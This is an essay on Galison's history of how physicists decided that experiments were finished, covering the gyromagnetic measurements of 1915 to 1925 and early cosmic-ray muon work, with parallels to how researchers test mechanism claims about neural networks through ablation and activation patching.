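# How physicists decided that an experiment was finished, and what would settle a claim about a neural network's mechanism

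## Galison's question and the ideas needed to follow it

Peter Galison took his doctorate at Harvard in both physics and the history of science. His book *How Experiments End* (1987) is about the weeks or years when physicists are collecting data but do not yet know whether they have found anything, a stage that readers of scientific papers rarely see. Galison asked what persuaded experimenters that they had found a real effect and not an artefact, meaning something that their equipment or surroundings had produced, and what convinced them that the work was over. Both questions open his earlier article *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (1983), which he reworked for the book. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, face much the same questions about their own results.

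Most historians had skipped this stage. A typical account of a twentieth-century experiment gave the design and then the result. In *How Experiments End*, the thesis that became the book, Galison (1983) argued that this was partly because historians were interested in theory, and a historian following quantum mechanics or relativity needs to know only what an experiment was for and how it came out. In a review of the book, Hendry (1989) wrote that sociologists of science had done little better, because they had challenged the idea that experiments deliver objective knowledge without learning much about how people carry them out.

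Galison also had a logical reason to care about how experiments end. Every experimental result rests on the unspoken condition that all other things were equal, with no stray magnetic field, unnoticed particle or wiring fault. Nobody can check everything that might interfere, even in principle, because the list is endless. Experimenters stop checking anyway, and Galison wanted to know what made them stop in particular cases. In this report, a *stopping criterion* is a condition that, once met, justifies ending the search for error and accepting a result.

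Published papers are a poor source for how physicists decided that an experiment was finished. Experimenters know the weaknesses of their equipment but publish only a short version of their reasons for believing the result, and Hendry notes that the result is often more convincing to its audience than to the person who obtained it. For the most recent of his cases, Galison therefore interviewed the physicists and read internal memoranda, minutes of meetings, log books and draft papers. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1990) restated Galison's title as a question about evidence: what makes a body of data compelling grounds for settling an issue? He added that plenty of experiments end for duller reasons, when the workers have salvaged enough to continue their careers, but those endings are not at issue here.

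### Signal, background and error

Much of the argument in the physics cases is about subtracting effects that resemble the one an experimenter is looking for. Both nature and the laboratory produce these look-alikes. In a review of *How Experiments End*, Franklin (1988) stressed Galison's point that eliminating them is central to experimental work.

In an invented example, physicists looking for a rare kind of particle collision record 100 events with the right appearance in one month. Neutrons knocked out of the surrounding walls can cause events that look exactly the same. These are the *background*, which means events or effects that look like the effect sought but have another cause. The physicists expect 60 of them, give or take 5. The *signal* is what remains after they subtract the background from their observations, here 40 events.

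A figure like this 60 often comes from a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a calculation that uses random draws to estimate how often a process would produce a given observation. A program gives an imaginary neutron a starting point, a direction and an energy, all drawn at random from ranges that earlier measurements support. It then draws a distance for the neutron to travel before it hits something, and records whether the collision would have been mistaken for a real event. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. If 600 of the imaginary neutrons produce a fake, the chance that any one neutron does so is 0.6 per cent. If about 10,000 real neutrons entered the detector during the month, the group should expect 60 fakes.

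Whether an excess of 40 is enough to believe in depends first on *random error*, the scatter that differs from one repetition to the next and averages out in the long run. Counts of independent events scatter by roughly the square root of the number expected, so a background of 60 would typically vary by about 8 from month to month. Combining this with the uncertainty of 5 in the background estimate gives a standard deviation, the usual unit of scatter, of about 9 (the square root of 60 + 25). The excess is more than four times as large, so chance would hardly ever produce it.

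Suppose the group has underestimated the background by 30. Perhaps 15,000 neutrons came in rather than 10,000, because nobody had thought about the concrete under the floor. The true background is then 90, and the excess falls to 10. Since a background of 90 typically varies by more than 9 by chance, the same 100 events are now very weak evidence of a signal. (If the group had instead overestimated the background by 30, the true background would be 30 and the signal 70.) The ±5 included neither error, since it covered only the uncertainties the group had thought of.

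A mistake like this is a *systematic error*, an error that shifts every measurement the same way, so repeating the measurement does not reveal it. More data can even make the wrong answer look more certain. If no signal exists, the group will on average see 90 events in a month where it expects 60, a false excess of a little over three standard deviations. After a hundred months it will have about 9,000 events against a prediction of 6,000 ± 500, and the false excess will have grown to nearly six standard deviations.

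This happens in real physics. Franklin cites measurements of a quantity that describes how an unstable particle, the neutral kaon, decays. The average results from before and after 1973 differ by eight standard deviations, which is close to impossible if both sets of measurements were sound. Some of the experimenters had overlooked a source of error, so their stated errors did not include it.

One defence against background is a *cut*, a rule for discarding events, such as those below a minimum energy. If neutrons mostly cause low-energy events, a cut might remove 50 of the 60 expected fakes and only 10 of the 40 real events. That leaves 40 events, of which the group expects 10 to be fake. If the background is again 50% larger than expected, 15 are fake instead of 10, and most of the signal survives. But a cut can also remove much of the data. Galison describes physicists who lost the vast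 majority of their events when they raised their minimum energy to exclude neutrons. Experimenters also have to choose their cuts, and a group that keeps adjusting them until an effect appears has partly created the effect.

### Three eras and rival groups

Galison examined the question through three episodes. Between 1915 and 1925, Albert Einstein, Wander de Haas, Samuel Barnett and others measured the gyromagnetic effect, the link between an iron bar's magnetisation and its rotation, and some of them stopped at a value that physicists later rejected. In the 1930s, two American groups studying cosmic rays, particles that reach the Earth from space, concluded that the rays contain a particle heavier than the electron and lighter than the proton, now called the muon. In the early 1970s, two collaborations, one at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and one at an accelerator in Illinois,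 looked for weak neutral currents, a form of the weak nuclear force in which the interacting particles keep their electric charge.

He spread the cases across the century because he suspected that the standard of convincing evidence had changed over that time. The equipment of 1915 was of a nineteenth-century type, and one or two people could know all its quirks. More than seventy physicists signed the early reports on neutral currents, and none of them could have known the whole machine that well. Comparing rival groups also brings out standards that each side took for granted, because people who look for the same effect with different instruments and habits of work find different things persuasive.

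Each episode also includes a serious mistake, which is partly why Galison chose it. When capable physicists stopped at a wrong answer, or for a while denied a right one, they must have decided on some grounds, and a historian can ask what those grounds were. When an experiment turns out well, the decision to stop is harder to see, because in hindsight the physicists seem simply to have recognized what was there all along.

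Galison gives each episode a long chapter in his book, then adds two chapters of general argument. One covers the theoretical and experimental commitments that limit what a physicist will accept, and two ways a result grows stronger, which he calls directness and stability. The other covers the growth of experiments in size and complexity. Catherine Allamel-Raffin, who summarised the book for the Université de Lorraine, describes the experimenter's work as an effort to rule out alternative interpretations of a phenomenon, culminating in the decision to stop. This way of putting Galison's thesis is the easiest to apply to neural networks.

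### What there is to see inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model the input is text, which the program cuts into short pieces and replaces with numbers, and the output is a probability for each piece that might come next. The calculation passes through a series of *layers*, each of which takes the output of the one before. In a simple layer, one unit with two inputs works like this:

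a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The inputs are x₁ and x₂. The *weights* w₁ and w₂ set how much each input counts, b is a fixed offset, and the result a is the unit's *activation*. With weights of 2 and −1 and no offset, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −1, which the formula turns into 0. During training, a program adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are good. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations are different for every input. Since nobody picks the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance what method the finished network uses.

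Most current language models are transformers, a design that also contains *attention heads*. A head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into fractions that add up to 1, and uses those fractions to mix information from these positions into the current position. In "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might draw mostly on "France". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads and about 124 million weights.

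A *mechanism claim* is a statement that a network produces a behaviour by particular internal steps. One example is the claim that one head retrieves a country's name and a later layer converts it into the name of the capital. The components in such a claim make up a *circuit*, the part of the network that carries out the task if the claim is right.

Researchers test these claims by interfering with the network's calculation. *Ablation* means removing a component's output or replacing it, for example with zero or its average over many inputs, to see what changes. *Activation patching* means copying internal values from one run of a network into another to test what they cause. For example, a researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Italy is", but replaces one head's output with the stored value from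 the France prompt and lets the rest of the calculation continue as usual. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the head's output carries something that affects the choice of capital. If the answer doesn't change, either the head's output carries nothing of the kind or another part of the network has compensated for the replacement.

### Why complete access does not settle the explanation

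The physicists in Galison's cases had to infer what had happened inside their apparatus. Someone who studies a neural network can read every weight and activation, and can run the same input again and get the same numbers. The full list of multiplications and additions correctly describes how the network produced its output, but a mechanism claim must also group millions of those operations into a few steps and give each step a meaning. The arithmetic does not show which operations belong together or what each step means.

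A unit might have a high activation at "France", "Italy" and every other country in fifty sentences about capitals. It may respond to countries, or it may respond to whatever follows "capital of", in which case its activation would be just as high at "Texas". The activations from all fifty sentences fit both explanations. Another fifty sentences of the same form would not help, because the error comes from the choice of sentences and skews every result the same way. Another hundred months did not help the physicists with their neutrons for the same reason. Testing "She flew to France" would distinguish the two explanations, but an investigator would have no reason to try it without having already thought of the second one.

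Interfering with a network can also mislead. Suppose two heads both supply the name of the country and the next layer uses whichever output is larger. Removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, so an investigator who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Conversely, a head can seem to matter when it carries no information about countries. It might add 5 to a running total whatever the text is, while the weights of a later layer subtract the 5 again. Setting that head to zero throws off everything downstream, and the network fails to name the capital. Ablation therefore has a background in the physicists' sense. If removing a chosen head lowers accuracy by 40 points, and removing a head picked at random lowers it by 30, then general damage could account for most of the loss.

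Researchers also can't test every candidate. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different subsets, and that count doesn't include the possible explanations of what each head does. Researchers score a proposed circuit by its *faithfulness*, which is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. But more than one subset may score well, and a subset with a high score may not work the way its discoverers describe.

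An investigator with perfect access to a network still cannot exclude every rival explanation, just as an experimenter cannot exclude every disturbance on an endless list. Both have to stop at some point and should give readers a reason for stopping there. For networks, the open question is which rival explanations an investigator must exclude before a mechanism claim is settled.

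## The gyromagnetic experiments, 1915 to 1925

In January 1915, Albert Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas were doing an experiment in a Berlin laboratory. They hung a small iron cylinder on a thread and magnetised it, which made it twist slightly. From the twist they calculated a ratio that came within 2 per cent of the exact value given by theory. The value now accepted is about half as large. Galison's *Theoretical Predispositions in Experimental Physics* (1982) traces how they came to stop at the wrong number and how other physicists corrected it over the next ten years.

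Einstein and de Haas were testing a hypothesis André-Marie Ampère proposed in the 1820s, that a magnet owes its magnetism to electric currents circling around its molecules. By 1915 the obvious candidates for these currents were orbiting electrons. That raised a serious difficulty, because an orbiting electron should radiate its energy away, and the magnet should lose its magnetism. In *Experimental proof of the existence of Ampere's molecular currents* (1915), Einstein and de Haas thought there was as much to say against the hypothesis as for it.

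Einstein had his own reason for hoping it was true. If electrons kept circling at absolute zero, they would still have energy at that temperature. He wanted evidence for this "zero-point energy" because part of an earlier argument he had made for it had failed. On 12 February he told his friend Michele Besso that the experiment would soon be finished and would prove that this energy exists.

### The ratio that theory predicted

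The prediction takes a few lines. An electron of mass m that moves round a circle of radius r at speed v has angular momentum (its quantity of rotation)

L = mvr

It passes any given point on the circle v/(2πr) times a second. If its charge is e, that amounts to a current of ev/(2πr). The magnetic moment, which measures the strength of the loop as a magnet, is the current times the area of the circle:

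M = ev/(2πr) × πr² = evr/2

Dividing the first by the second gives

L/M = 2m/e

The ratio of an orbiting electron's angular momentum to its magnetic moment doesn't depend on the electron's speed or the radius of its orbit. Every orbiting electron therefore has the same ratio, and so does a whole bar of iron if orbiting electrons are the only source of its magnetism. Physicists already knew the electron's charge and mass well enough to calculate the ratio as 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ in the units of the time.

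Physicists compare other cases with this one by means of the *g-factor*, which they define by

L/M = (2m/e) × (1/g)

An orbiting electron has g = 1. A larger g means less angular momentum for the same amount of magnetism. For a spinning ball with its mass spread evenly throughout and all its charge on the surface, g is 5/3, and Galison notes that other arrangements of charge and mass could give any value. The measured g is therefore evidence about what is moving inside the iron.

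Each orbiting electron acts like a gyroscope. In unmagnetised iron the gyroscopes point in all directions and their angular momenta cancel. Magnetising the iron lines them up, which gives the electrons a net angular momentum. If nothing outside twists the bar, the rest of the iron must turn the other way to keep the total at zero. Owen Richardson at Princeton had derived the same ratio and looked for this rotation in 1907 and 1908, without success. Einstein and de Haas did not know about his attempt when they built their apparatus.

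### The apparatus in Berlin

Einstein and de Haas calculated that completely reversing the magnetisation of a cylinder with a radius of 1 mm would make it rotate at only 0.006 radians per second, or about one turn in 17 minutes. They thought this was easy enough to observe, but they could not reverse the current just once and watch, because the coil's uneven magnetic field would have thrown the cylinder about irregularly and hidden the effect.

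Einstein and de Haas therefore used resonance. The cylinder hung inside a coil on a glass thread 8 cm long. An alternating current in the coil took the cylinder's magnetisation through about 46 full cycles a second, and each reversal twisted the cylinder slightly. Moving a clamp changed the free length of the thread, and therefore the frequency at which the cylinder naturally twisted back and forth. When the two frequencies matched, the small twists added up. They found that changing the thread's length by 1 mm was enough to make the motion appear or disappear.

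The swing was still far too small to see directly. Einstein and de Haas made a lightweight mirror from a silvered microscope cover glass and attached it to the cylinder. A lamp shone on the mirror, which reflected the light onto a scale 45 cm away. When the cylinder swung, the spot of light spread into a band, and they read the band's width off the scale.

To get from the width of the band to the ratio L/M, they needed to know the damping, the friction that takes energy out of the swing. At resonance only damping limits the motion, so a wide band could mean either a strong twist or little friction. In principle they could have let the cylinder swing freely and timed how fast the motion died away, but the deflections were too small for that. Instead they changed the frequency of the current in small steps and plotted how the swing grew and shrank on either side of resonance. Strong damping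 gives a low, broad curve and weak damping a tall, narrow one. In Galison's notation, the damping constant is

P = I × v × √(b²/(1 − b²))

where I is the cylinder's moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned), b is the swing as a fraction of its maximum, and v is the width of the curve at that height, as an angular frequency. At the height where the swing has fallen to 71 per cent of its maximum, the square root equals 1, and the damping constant is just the moment of inertia times the width.

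### Disturbances thousands of times larger than the effect

A magnetised cylinder in a magnetic field also twists the way a compass needle does. This background twisting alternates with the current, as the signal does, so resonance magnifies both.

Galison estimated that the gyromagnetic effect exerts a torque, or twisting force, of about 0.005 erg. If the cylinder is 1 per cent out of line with the coil, some of its magnetism points sideways, and he estimated that the Earth's field acts on that part with a torque of about 10 ergs, 2,000 times the signal. The Earth's field can also magnetise the iron sideways by itself. If the coil's own field has a stray sideways part of 1 per cent, Galison puts the resulting torque at about 1,000 ergs, 200,000 times the signal.

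The last figure looks too high. It assumes that the Earth's field gave the cylinder a sideways magnetic moment of about 2,000 units, but Einstein and de Haas put the moment of their cylinder at only 470 when it was fully magnetised along its length. Even a ten-thousandth of Galison's figure would be twenty times the signal. For the misalignment alone, reducing its effect to a tenth of the signal just by cancelling the Earth's field would have meant cancelling all but one part in 20,000 of that field.

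Einstein and de Haas surrounded the apparatus with hoops of wire, a metre in radius, whose current produced a field opposite to the Earth's. Then they turned the suspension to different angles and compared the swings. A leftover field would have affected the cylinder more at some angles than at others. They saw no such variation and accepted that the Earth's field was cancelled. They also repeated the experiment with a rod of the same size that conducted electricity but could not be magnetised. This ruled out a twist from eddy currents, which a changing magnetic field sets up in any metal. After going through the disturbances they had thought of, they wrote that "so far as we can see" no others had the same frequency as the current.

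The gyromagnetic torque is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the magnetisation, while the torque from misalignment keeps in step with it, so the timing of the swing helps show what caused it. Einstein and de Haas tried to use the timing to check that the circulating charges were negative, but they made a mistake in applying the method, and in their English paper they wrote this part of the work off as a failure. They relied on agreement with theory instead, arguing that the charges were very probably negative because the size of the effect agreed with the value calculated for negative electrons. Einstein later corrected the timing argument, after the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had pointed out an error in it.

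### How they arrived at 1.02

In their first measurement, Einstein and de Haas expected a band 0.65 cm wide but saw one of 0.45 cm, which corresponds to a g of about 1.4. They plausibly attributed the difference to the calculation's assumption that the magnetisation reversed instantly. In a coil as weak as theirs it did not, so 0.65 cm was an upper limit. They also could not determine the damping accurately. They called the result a satisfactory confirmation that lacked precision, and modified the apparatus.

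The new coil was 62 cm long and the new cylinder 16 cm long and 1.7 mm thick, which allowed faster reversals. They moved the scale back to 145 cm and used the resonance curve to find the damping. This time they measured L/M as 1.11 × 10⁻⁷, against the predicted 1.13 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a g-factor of 1.02 ± 0.10. They warned that the close agreement might be accidental, since the uncertainty was about 10 per cent, but considered the theory at least approximately confirmed.

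They had taken seven points from the resonance curve but used only four. If they had described the damping correctly, one combination of width and height should have been the same at every point. In their table it is 0.120, 0.130, 0.124 and 0.121 for the four largest deflections, then falls to 0.114, 0.108 and 0.096 for the three smallest. They said they dropped those three because they could not measure small deflections precisely enough. Galison estimates that keeping them would have raised g by about 5 per cent, and averaging all seven figures gives an increase closer to 7 per cent. Either way, dropping the points does not explain an error of a factor of two.

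The steady fall in the last figures is more interesting than the average, because imprecise readings should scatter in both directions. The smallest deflection alone would have given a g of about 1.3. Einstein seems to have noticed, since the editors of his collected papers cite a letter in which he said the results for small deflections seemed systematically wrong.

Einstein and de Haas used several quantities in their calculation that they had not measured. They calculated the coil's field from its dimensions and windings, and they estimated the cylinder's magnetisation from a standard curve for the material, without knowing whether their iron matched it. They used 1,260 units per cubic centimetre in the German version of the paper and 1,300 in the English one. The calculated L/M is inversely proportional to the magnetisation, so they would have needed a value of about 2,600 to get g =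 2. Iron can't be magnetised that strongly, so this cannot have been the only large error.

They measured the moment of inertia and got 0.0065 for the first cylinder, compared with a calculated value of 0.0045, so calculated values could evidently be far off. The frequencies were also uncertain. Their meter worked in steps of half a cycle per second, while the points they kept all lay within about 0.6 of a cycle per second of one another. For nearly all of the curve, they had to infer the frequency from ammeter readings, and any error in the curve's width caused an error in the damping and therefore in g.

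De Haas, by then back in Holland, built a better version later in 1915. He wound the coil directly onto the iron so the two could not be misaligned, and got 1.2. In print he called the agreement with theory quite satisfactory. Einstein wrote to him that he could believe the discrepancy was real and that, if so, it would be very significant. Neither pursued the discrepancy at the time.

### Barnett's journey from 2.3 to 1 and back

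Samuel Barnett, then at Ohio State University, had started from a different question, whether the Earth is magnetic because it rotates. He spun a steel rod and looked for a magnetic field, which is the Einstein–de Haas experiment in reverse. Rotation tends to turn the small gyroscopes in the rod towards its axis, and the resulting magnetisation depends on the same ratio L/M. For orbiting electrons Barnett expected the equivalent of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ gauss for each revolution per second. In 1915 he found less than half of that, corresponding to g = 2.3. This did not trouble him, because positive charges circulating in the opposite direction could account for the shortfall.

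Einstein and de Haas learned of this work within months and acknowledged it in the autumn of 1915 in *Comment on Our Paper*. *Ampère's Molecular Currents*, an essay by the editors of Einstein's papers, points out that the comment did not mention the disagreement and described the two experiments as complementing each other most satisfactorily. Some other physicists who compared the numbers preferred Einstein's. *On the history of the Einstein-de Haas effect* (Frenkel, 1979) gives as examples Richardson and Pyotr Kapitsa, the latter in a Russian review.

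By 1917 Barnett too had accepted that g was 1. Using a magnetometer, which was more sensitive than his old instrument but also picked up more disturbances, he measured values from 1.1 to 1.4 for iron, nickel and cobalt. He wrote that the experimental errors were too large for the discrepancies to matter, and that his results confirmed the orbiting-electron value "both qualitatively and quantitatively". Galison also noticed that Barnett's introduction gave a value of about 2.0 for his earlier work, where the 1915 paper had given 2.3. The 2.0 came from runs in 1914 that Barnett had previously left out because he had not cancelled the Earth's field well enough. Galison suspects that Barnett wanted to show that his results predated Einstein's, and thinks it evident that he now expected g to be 1.

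Three years later Barnett replaced the iron rods in the magnetometer with copper ones. Copper is not ferromagnetic, so the instrument should not have responded, but eddy currents produced a reading. This measured the background directly, and Barnett thought it explained at least part of the difference between his 1915 and 1917 results. The iron rods now gave values of about 2. In 1922 he described the 1917 results as "intermediate" between two values and did not mention that he had once taken them to confirm the theory.

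The last stage took place in California, where Barnett and his wife, L. J. H. Barnett, finished a very long study in 1925. It has separate sections on air currents, friction in the bearings, shifts of the rotor along its axis and small differences between left-handed and right-handed speeds. Barnett also identified trolley cars passing outside as a source of error. After 159 sets of observations they reported a value of 1.89, which they believed accurate to 2 per cent.

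### What the other laboratories did differently

While Barnett was changing his mind, three physicists in three countries published values close to 2. John Quincy Stewart at Princeton changed the method most. Strong fields caused many of the disturbances, so he magnetised his samples beforehand and measured the twist as they lost their magnetism, because demagnetising iron takes a much weaker field than reversing its magnetisation. He used thin wires in place of a thick cylinder, and surrounded them with six square coils on the faces of a cube to cancel the Earth's field. To find any leftover field, he timed a sample's free swing with and without magnetisation, and adjusted the coils until the two times agreed. As a check, he magnetised samples in each direction and got equal and opposite twists. In 1918 he reported 2.0 ± 0.2.

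Emil Beck in Zurich kept the Einstein–de Haas method but improved its measurements. He built a device that registered very small differences in frequency, and he recorded the swing on photographic film so that he could measure the damping directly from the decay of the free motion. This gave him two separate measurements of the damping, which Einstein and de Haas had found only from the resonance curve. He also measured the coil's field and the cylinder's magnetisation, both of which they had calculated. His result was between 1.8 and 1.9.

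Beck had not expected this. He had described the experiment as a way to determine the charge-to-mass ratio of the electron, which makes sense only if g is known to be 1. When the answer came out wrong, he rechecked every cause of error he could think of and every change he had made to the original procedure. Einstein visited him, was impressed, and reported to de Haas that "a really good experimentalist" had found only half of the expected effect. G. Arvidsson in Uppsala also thought he was measuring the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. He had not yet seen Stewart's or Beck's results when he published a value of 2.12 in 1920, and the value worried him.

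De Haas held out longest. In December 1920 he sent Einstein a list of recent papers, most of which contradicted their joint result. The following spring he reviewed the evidence at the Solvay Congress, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels. He now presented the 1.4 and the 1.0 of 1915 as results of equal standing, and said that he and Einstein had blamed the first on experimental error because the second was close to theory. His own new measurements averaged about 1.55 in March 1921 and 1.1 in July. He said he was tempted to regard the question as still open. In Berlin, Einstein urged the Reichsanstalt, Germany's national standards laboratory, to settle it.

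In Bristol, A. P. Chattock and L. F. Bates modified Stewart's method and got 1.97 in 1922, and W. Sucksmith and Bates got 1.99 ± 0.024 there the next year. *The magnitude of the gyromagnetic ratio* (1923) noted that successive experimenters' values were settling at m/e, half the predicted ratio, and concluded that the assumptions behind the prediction needed to change.

Physicists had not yet agreed on an explanation for the number. Stewart believed that positive charges circulated in the opposite direction to the electrons. Beck considered both this idea and a new kind of electron. Barnett turned for a time to a theory by Max Abraham in which the electron is a spinning charged sphere. Physicists had largely settled on the number before they knew why it was right, so it is hard to argue that a new expectation had simply replaced the old one.

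The table lists the results and two later ones, by Barnett and by G. G. Scott of General Motors. Where Galison's text and his summary table give different figures, both appear. In one passage he dates Barnett's value of 1.929 to 1925, but in his table and his reference to the publication he dates it to the 1930s.

| Published | Experimenter | Place | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | Barnett | Ohio | 2.3 |
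| 1915 | Einstein and de Haas | Berlin | 1.02 ± 0.10 (about 1.4 set aside) |
| 1916 | de Haas | Holland | 1.2 |
| 1917 | Barnett | Ohio | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 1918 | Stewart | Princeton | 2.0 ± 0.2 or 1.96 ± 0.15 |
| 1919 | Beck | Zurich | 1.8 or 1.88 |
| 1920 | Arvidsson | Uppsala | 2.12 |
| 1921–22 | Barnett | Washington | about 2 |
| 1922 | Chattock and Bates | Bristol | 1.97 |
| 1923 | de Haas (measured in 1921) | Holland | 1.55 or 1.54 (March); 1.11 or 1.08 (July) |
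| 1923 | Sucksmith and Bates | Bristol | 1.99 ± 0.024 |
| 1925 | Barnett and Barnett | California | 1.89 ± 0.04 |
| 1931 | Barnett | California | 1.929 ± 0.006 |
| 1962 | Scott | General Motors | 1.919 ± 0.002 |

### Why the 10 per cent did not cover the error

Einstein and de Haas's result differed from the true value, g = 2, by almost ten times their stated uncertainty. De Haas later explained that the work had been rough. He and Einstein had done it in a very short time and were glad to detect the effect at all. They had borrowed irregularly wound coils made for another purpose, calculated the field and estimated the magnetisation. De Haas added that the original paper had mentioned all this.

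These were systematic errors, so the agreement between readings did not reveal them. An error of a fifth in the magnetisation would have affected every value equally, and the four values that Einstein and de Haas averaged would still have agreed to within a few per cent, as they did. Beck exposed the errors by measuring what his predecessors had calculated, and Stewart by removing the strong fields that caused much of the trouble. It is still unclear how much each fault contributed. Galison lists plausible causes but does not reconstruct how they add up to a factor of two, which may be impossible.

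### Galison's explanation and Kuhn's

The result was still close to the prediction. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, had offered a general explanation for such cases in 1961. He argued that experimenters testing a new theory often work at the limit of their equipment, where random error is large compared with the effect. The results are then so scattered that they fit more than one theory, and people read them as confirming the one they favour. Kuhn's example was Pierre-Simon Laplace's prediction of the speed of sound, which agreed to within 2.5 per cent with measurements by Delaroche and Bérard that now appear to be off by more than 40 per cent.

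The true value lies outside the scatter of the early results, so Kuhn's account does not fit the gyromagnetic experiments. Einstein and de Haas's range stops at 1.12 and Barnett's 1917 range at 1.4, so even an unprejudiced reader of either set of data would have rejected g = 2.

Galison's explanation combines a precise prediction with systematic errors that leave no visible trace. While a result disagrees with theory, an experimenter has an obvious reason to keep looking for errors. Once it agrees, that reason disappears, and the remaining errors go uncorrected. On this account, theory affects when experimenters stop looking for errors, not how they read the scale. Frenkel independently reached much the same view, writing that Einstein and de Haas evidently considered the work finished when their value approached the expected one. Partly to address this problem, physicists later developed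 blind analysis, which hides the final answer until the checks are complete.

The record supports fairly well the idea that physicists checked unexpected results more carefully than expected ones. When the first run gave 1.4, Einstein and de Haas looked for the reason, found a good one and modified the apparatus. When the second gave 1.02, they published, although they knew that they had not measured the field or the magnetisation. Beck expected 1 and got nearly 2, so he checked everything again, which made his result more trustworthy. But expectation does not explain everything, since Beck and Arvidsson both expected 1 and still published other values.

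De Haas's last measurements are harder to explain. By July 1921 he knew that at least four other physicists had found values near 2, and he had recently got 1.55 himself, yet he again got about 1.1. Galison does not identify the error. Perhaps de Haas's equipment or method had a persistent fault, or perhaps he was still more inclined to trust a number near 1.

Alfonso San Miguel and Bernard Pallandre suggest in *Revisiting the Einstein-de Haas experiment* (2024) that reluctance to challenge Einstein may also have delayed the acceptance of g = 2. That could help explain why Barnett changed his mind in 1917. But three others contradicted Einstein in print between 1918 and 1920, and he praised one of them, so I don't give their suggestion much weight.

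Experimenters could not have ignored theory, either. In 1861, James Clerk Maxwell built an apparatus to detect the gyroscopic effect of electric currents, and saw nothing. He did not know about electrons, so he could not calculate how large the effect should be. De Haas and his wife, the physicist Geertruida de Haas-Lorentz, later worked out that Maxwell's coil would have tilted by about 0.00013 radians, far too little for him to notice. Maxwell concluded that he could proceed as if the effect did not exist. If he had been able to predict its size, he would have known that his failure to see it meant very little.

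### What electron spin explained

The explanation for g = 2 came mainly from the study of light. Physicists had struggled to explain an anomaly in how magnetic fields split the spectral lines of atoms, and in 1922 Alfred Landé found a formula for it that contained a g-factor. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, two young physicists in Leiden, proposed that every electron has its own angular momentum, called *spin*, in addition to any orbital motion. Spin produces twice as much magnetism as orbital motion does for the same angular momentum, so g is 2 for a magnet whose magnetism comes only from spin.

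In iron, spin accounts for about 96 per cent of the magnetisation and orbital motion for the other 4. If f is the orbital share, then

L/M = (m/e)(1 − f) + (2m/e)f = (m/e)(1 + f)

which makes g equal to 2/(1 + f). With f = 0.04 this is 1.92, very close to Scott's measurement of 1962 and Barnett's of 1931. Sucksmith and Bates's 1.99, with its small stated error, was probably a little too high, although g varies from one material to another.

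Einstein and de Haas had therefore discovered a real effect, which still bears their names, but misidentified its cause. Frenkel points out that they published the experiment as proof that electrons circulate in orbits inside a magnet, yet the correct value of g shows that in iron those orbits contribute almost nothing to the magnetism.

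## The discovery of the muon, 1929 to 1937

Einstein and de Haas stopped too soon because a wrong measurement agreed with theory. Physicists who studied cosmic rays in the 1930s had the opposite problem, because their measurements disagreed with quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles. For about two years, many of them blamed the theory. The real cause was the muon, a particle nobody had yet identified. It has the same charge as the electron and, according to Europhysics News, 206 times the mass.

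### Particles that crossed a metre of lead

In 1929 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Werner Kolhörster put a block of metal between two Geiger–Müller counters. Each counter was a gas-filled metal tube with a wire along its axis and a high voltage between wire and tube. When a charged particle crosses the tube, it knocks electrons off a few gas atoms, these electrons free many more, and the tube gives a pulse of current. The pulse indicates that a charged particle passed through, but not which kind or how much energy it had. Bothe and Kolhörster found that their two counters discharged together more often than chance would explain, and concluded that single charged particles were crossing both counters and the metal.

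Their timing was poor because they judged it by watching two electroscopes. Bruno Rossi in Florence built a circuit that gave a signal only when all its counters fired at once. With three counters in a vertical line and lead between them, he found particles that seemed to have crossed more than a metre of lead.

Robert Millikan, who led cosmic-ray research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), held that cosmic rays were photons, particles of light, given off when atoms formed out of hydrogen in space. According to Galison, Millikan had matched this theory almost perfectly to his absorption measurements, using a formula that turned out to be wrong. In 1929 the theorist Robert Oppenheimer warned him that the corrected formula could differ by as much as 50 per cent. Millikan was a little disappointed but kept the theory.

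In 1934 Millikan and three younger colleagues, Carl Anderson, Seth Neddermeyer and William Pickering, argued that Rossi's coincidences were background. A photon travelling through the lead might free one electron near the first counter and others near the second and third. All three counters would then fire even though no charged particle had crossed the lead.

Jabez Street and Edward Stevenson at Harvard tested this by putting a cloud chamber between their counters. A cloud chamber holds a damp gas that cools when it suddenly expands. Droplets then form along the trail of charged atoms that a particle has left, so a camera can record the track. Anderson had been expanding his chamber at random moments, but Street and Stevenson used their counters to trigger the expansion, which produced far more useful photographs. In 1935 they reported that at least 90 per cent of their coincidences came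 from single particles, some of which had crossed 45 cm of lead, so the penetrating particles were real. Pickering (1936) came to largely agree in his doctoral thesis, estimating that perhaps 10 per cent of coincidences involved secondary particles.

### What a track could show

A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle, and the radius of the curve gives its momentum. The density of droplets along the track depends mainly on speed. A slow particle spends longer near each atom and ionises more of them, roughly in proportion to 1/v². Momentum and speed together give the mass.

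Fast particles are hard to tell apart because they all leave nearly the same track. Suppose three particles curve with a radius of 1.4 metres in a magnetic field of 7,000 gauss, about the strength that Street and Stevenson later used. The table gives energies in MeV, or millions of electronvolts. An electron accelerated through a million volts gains one MeV.

| Particle | Speed (light = 1) | Ionisation (fast electron = 1) | Energy of motion |
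|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | almost 1 | 1 | 300 MeV |
| Muon | 0.94 | 1.1 | 210 MeV |
| Proton | 0.30 | 11 | 47 MeV |

At this momentum the proton's track is unmistakable, but no one in the 1930s could have told a muon from an electron by counting droplets. At ten times this momentum the proton's ionisation also falls to 1.1, and all three tracks look alike.

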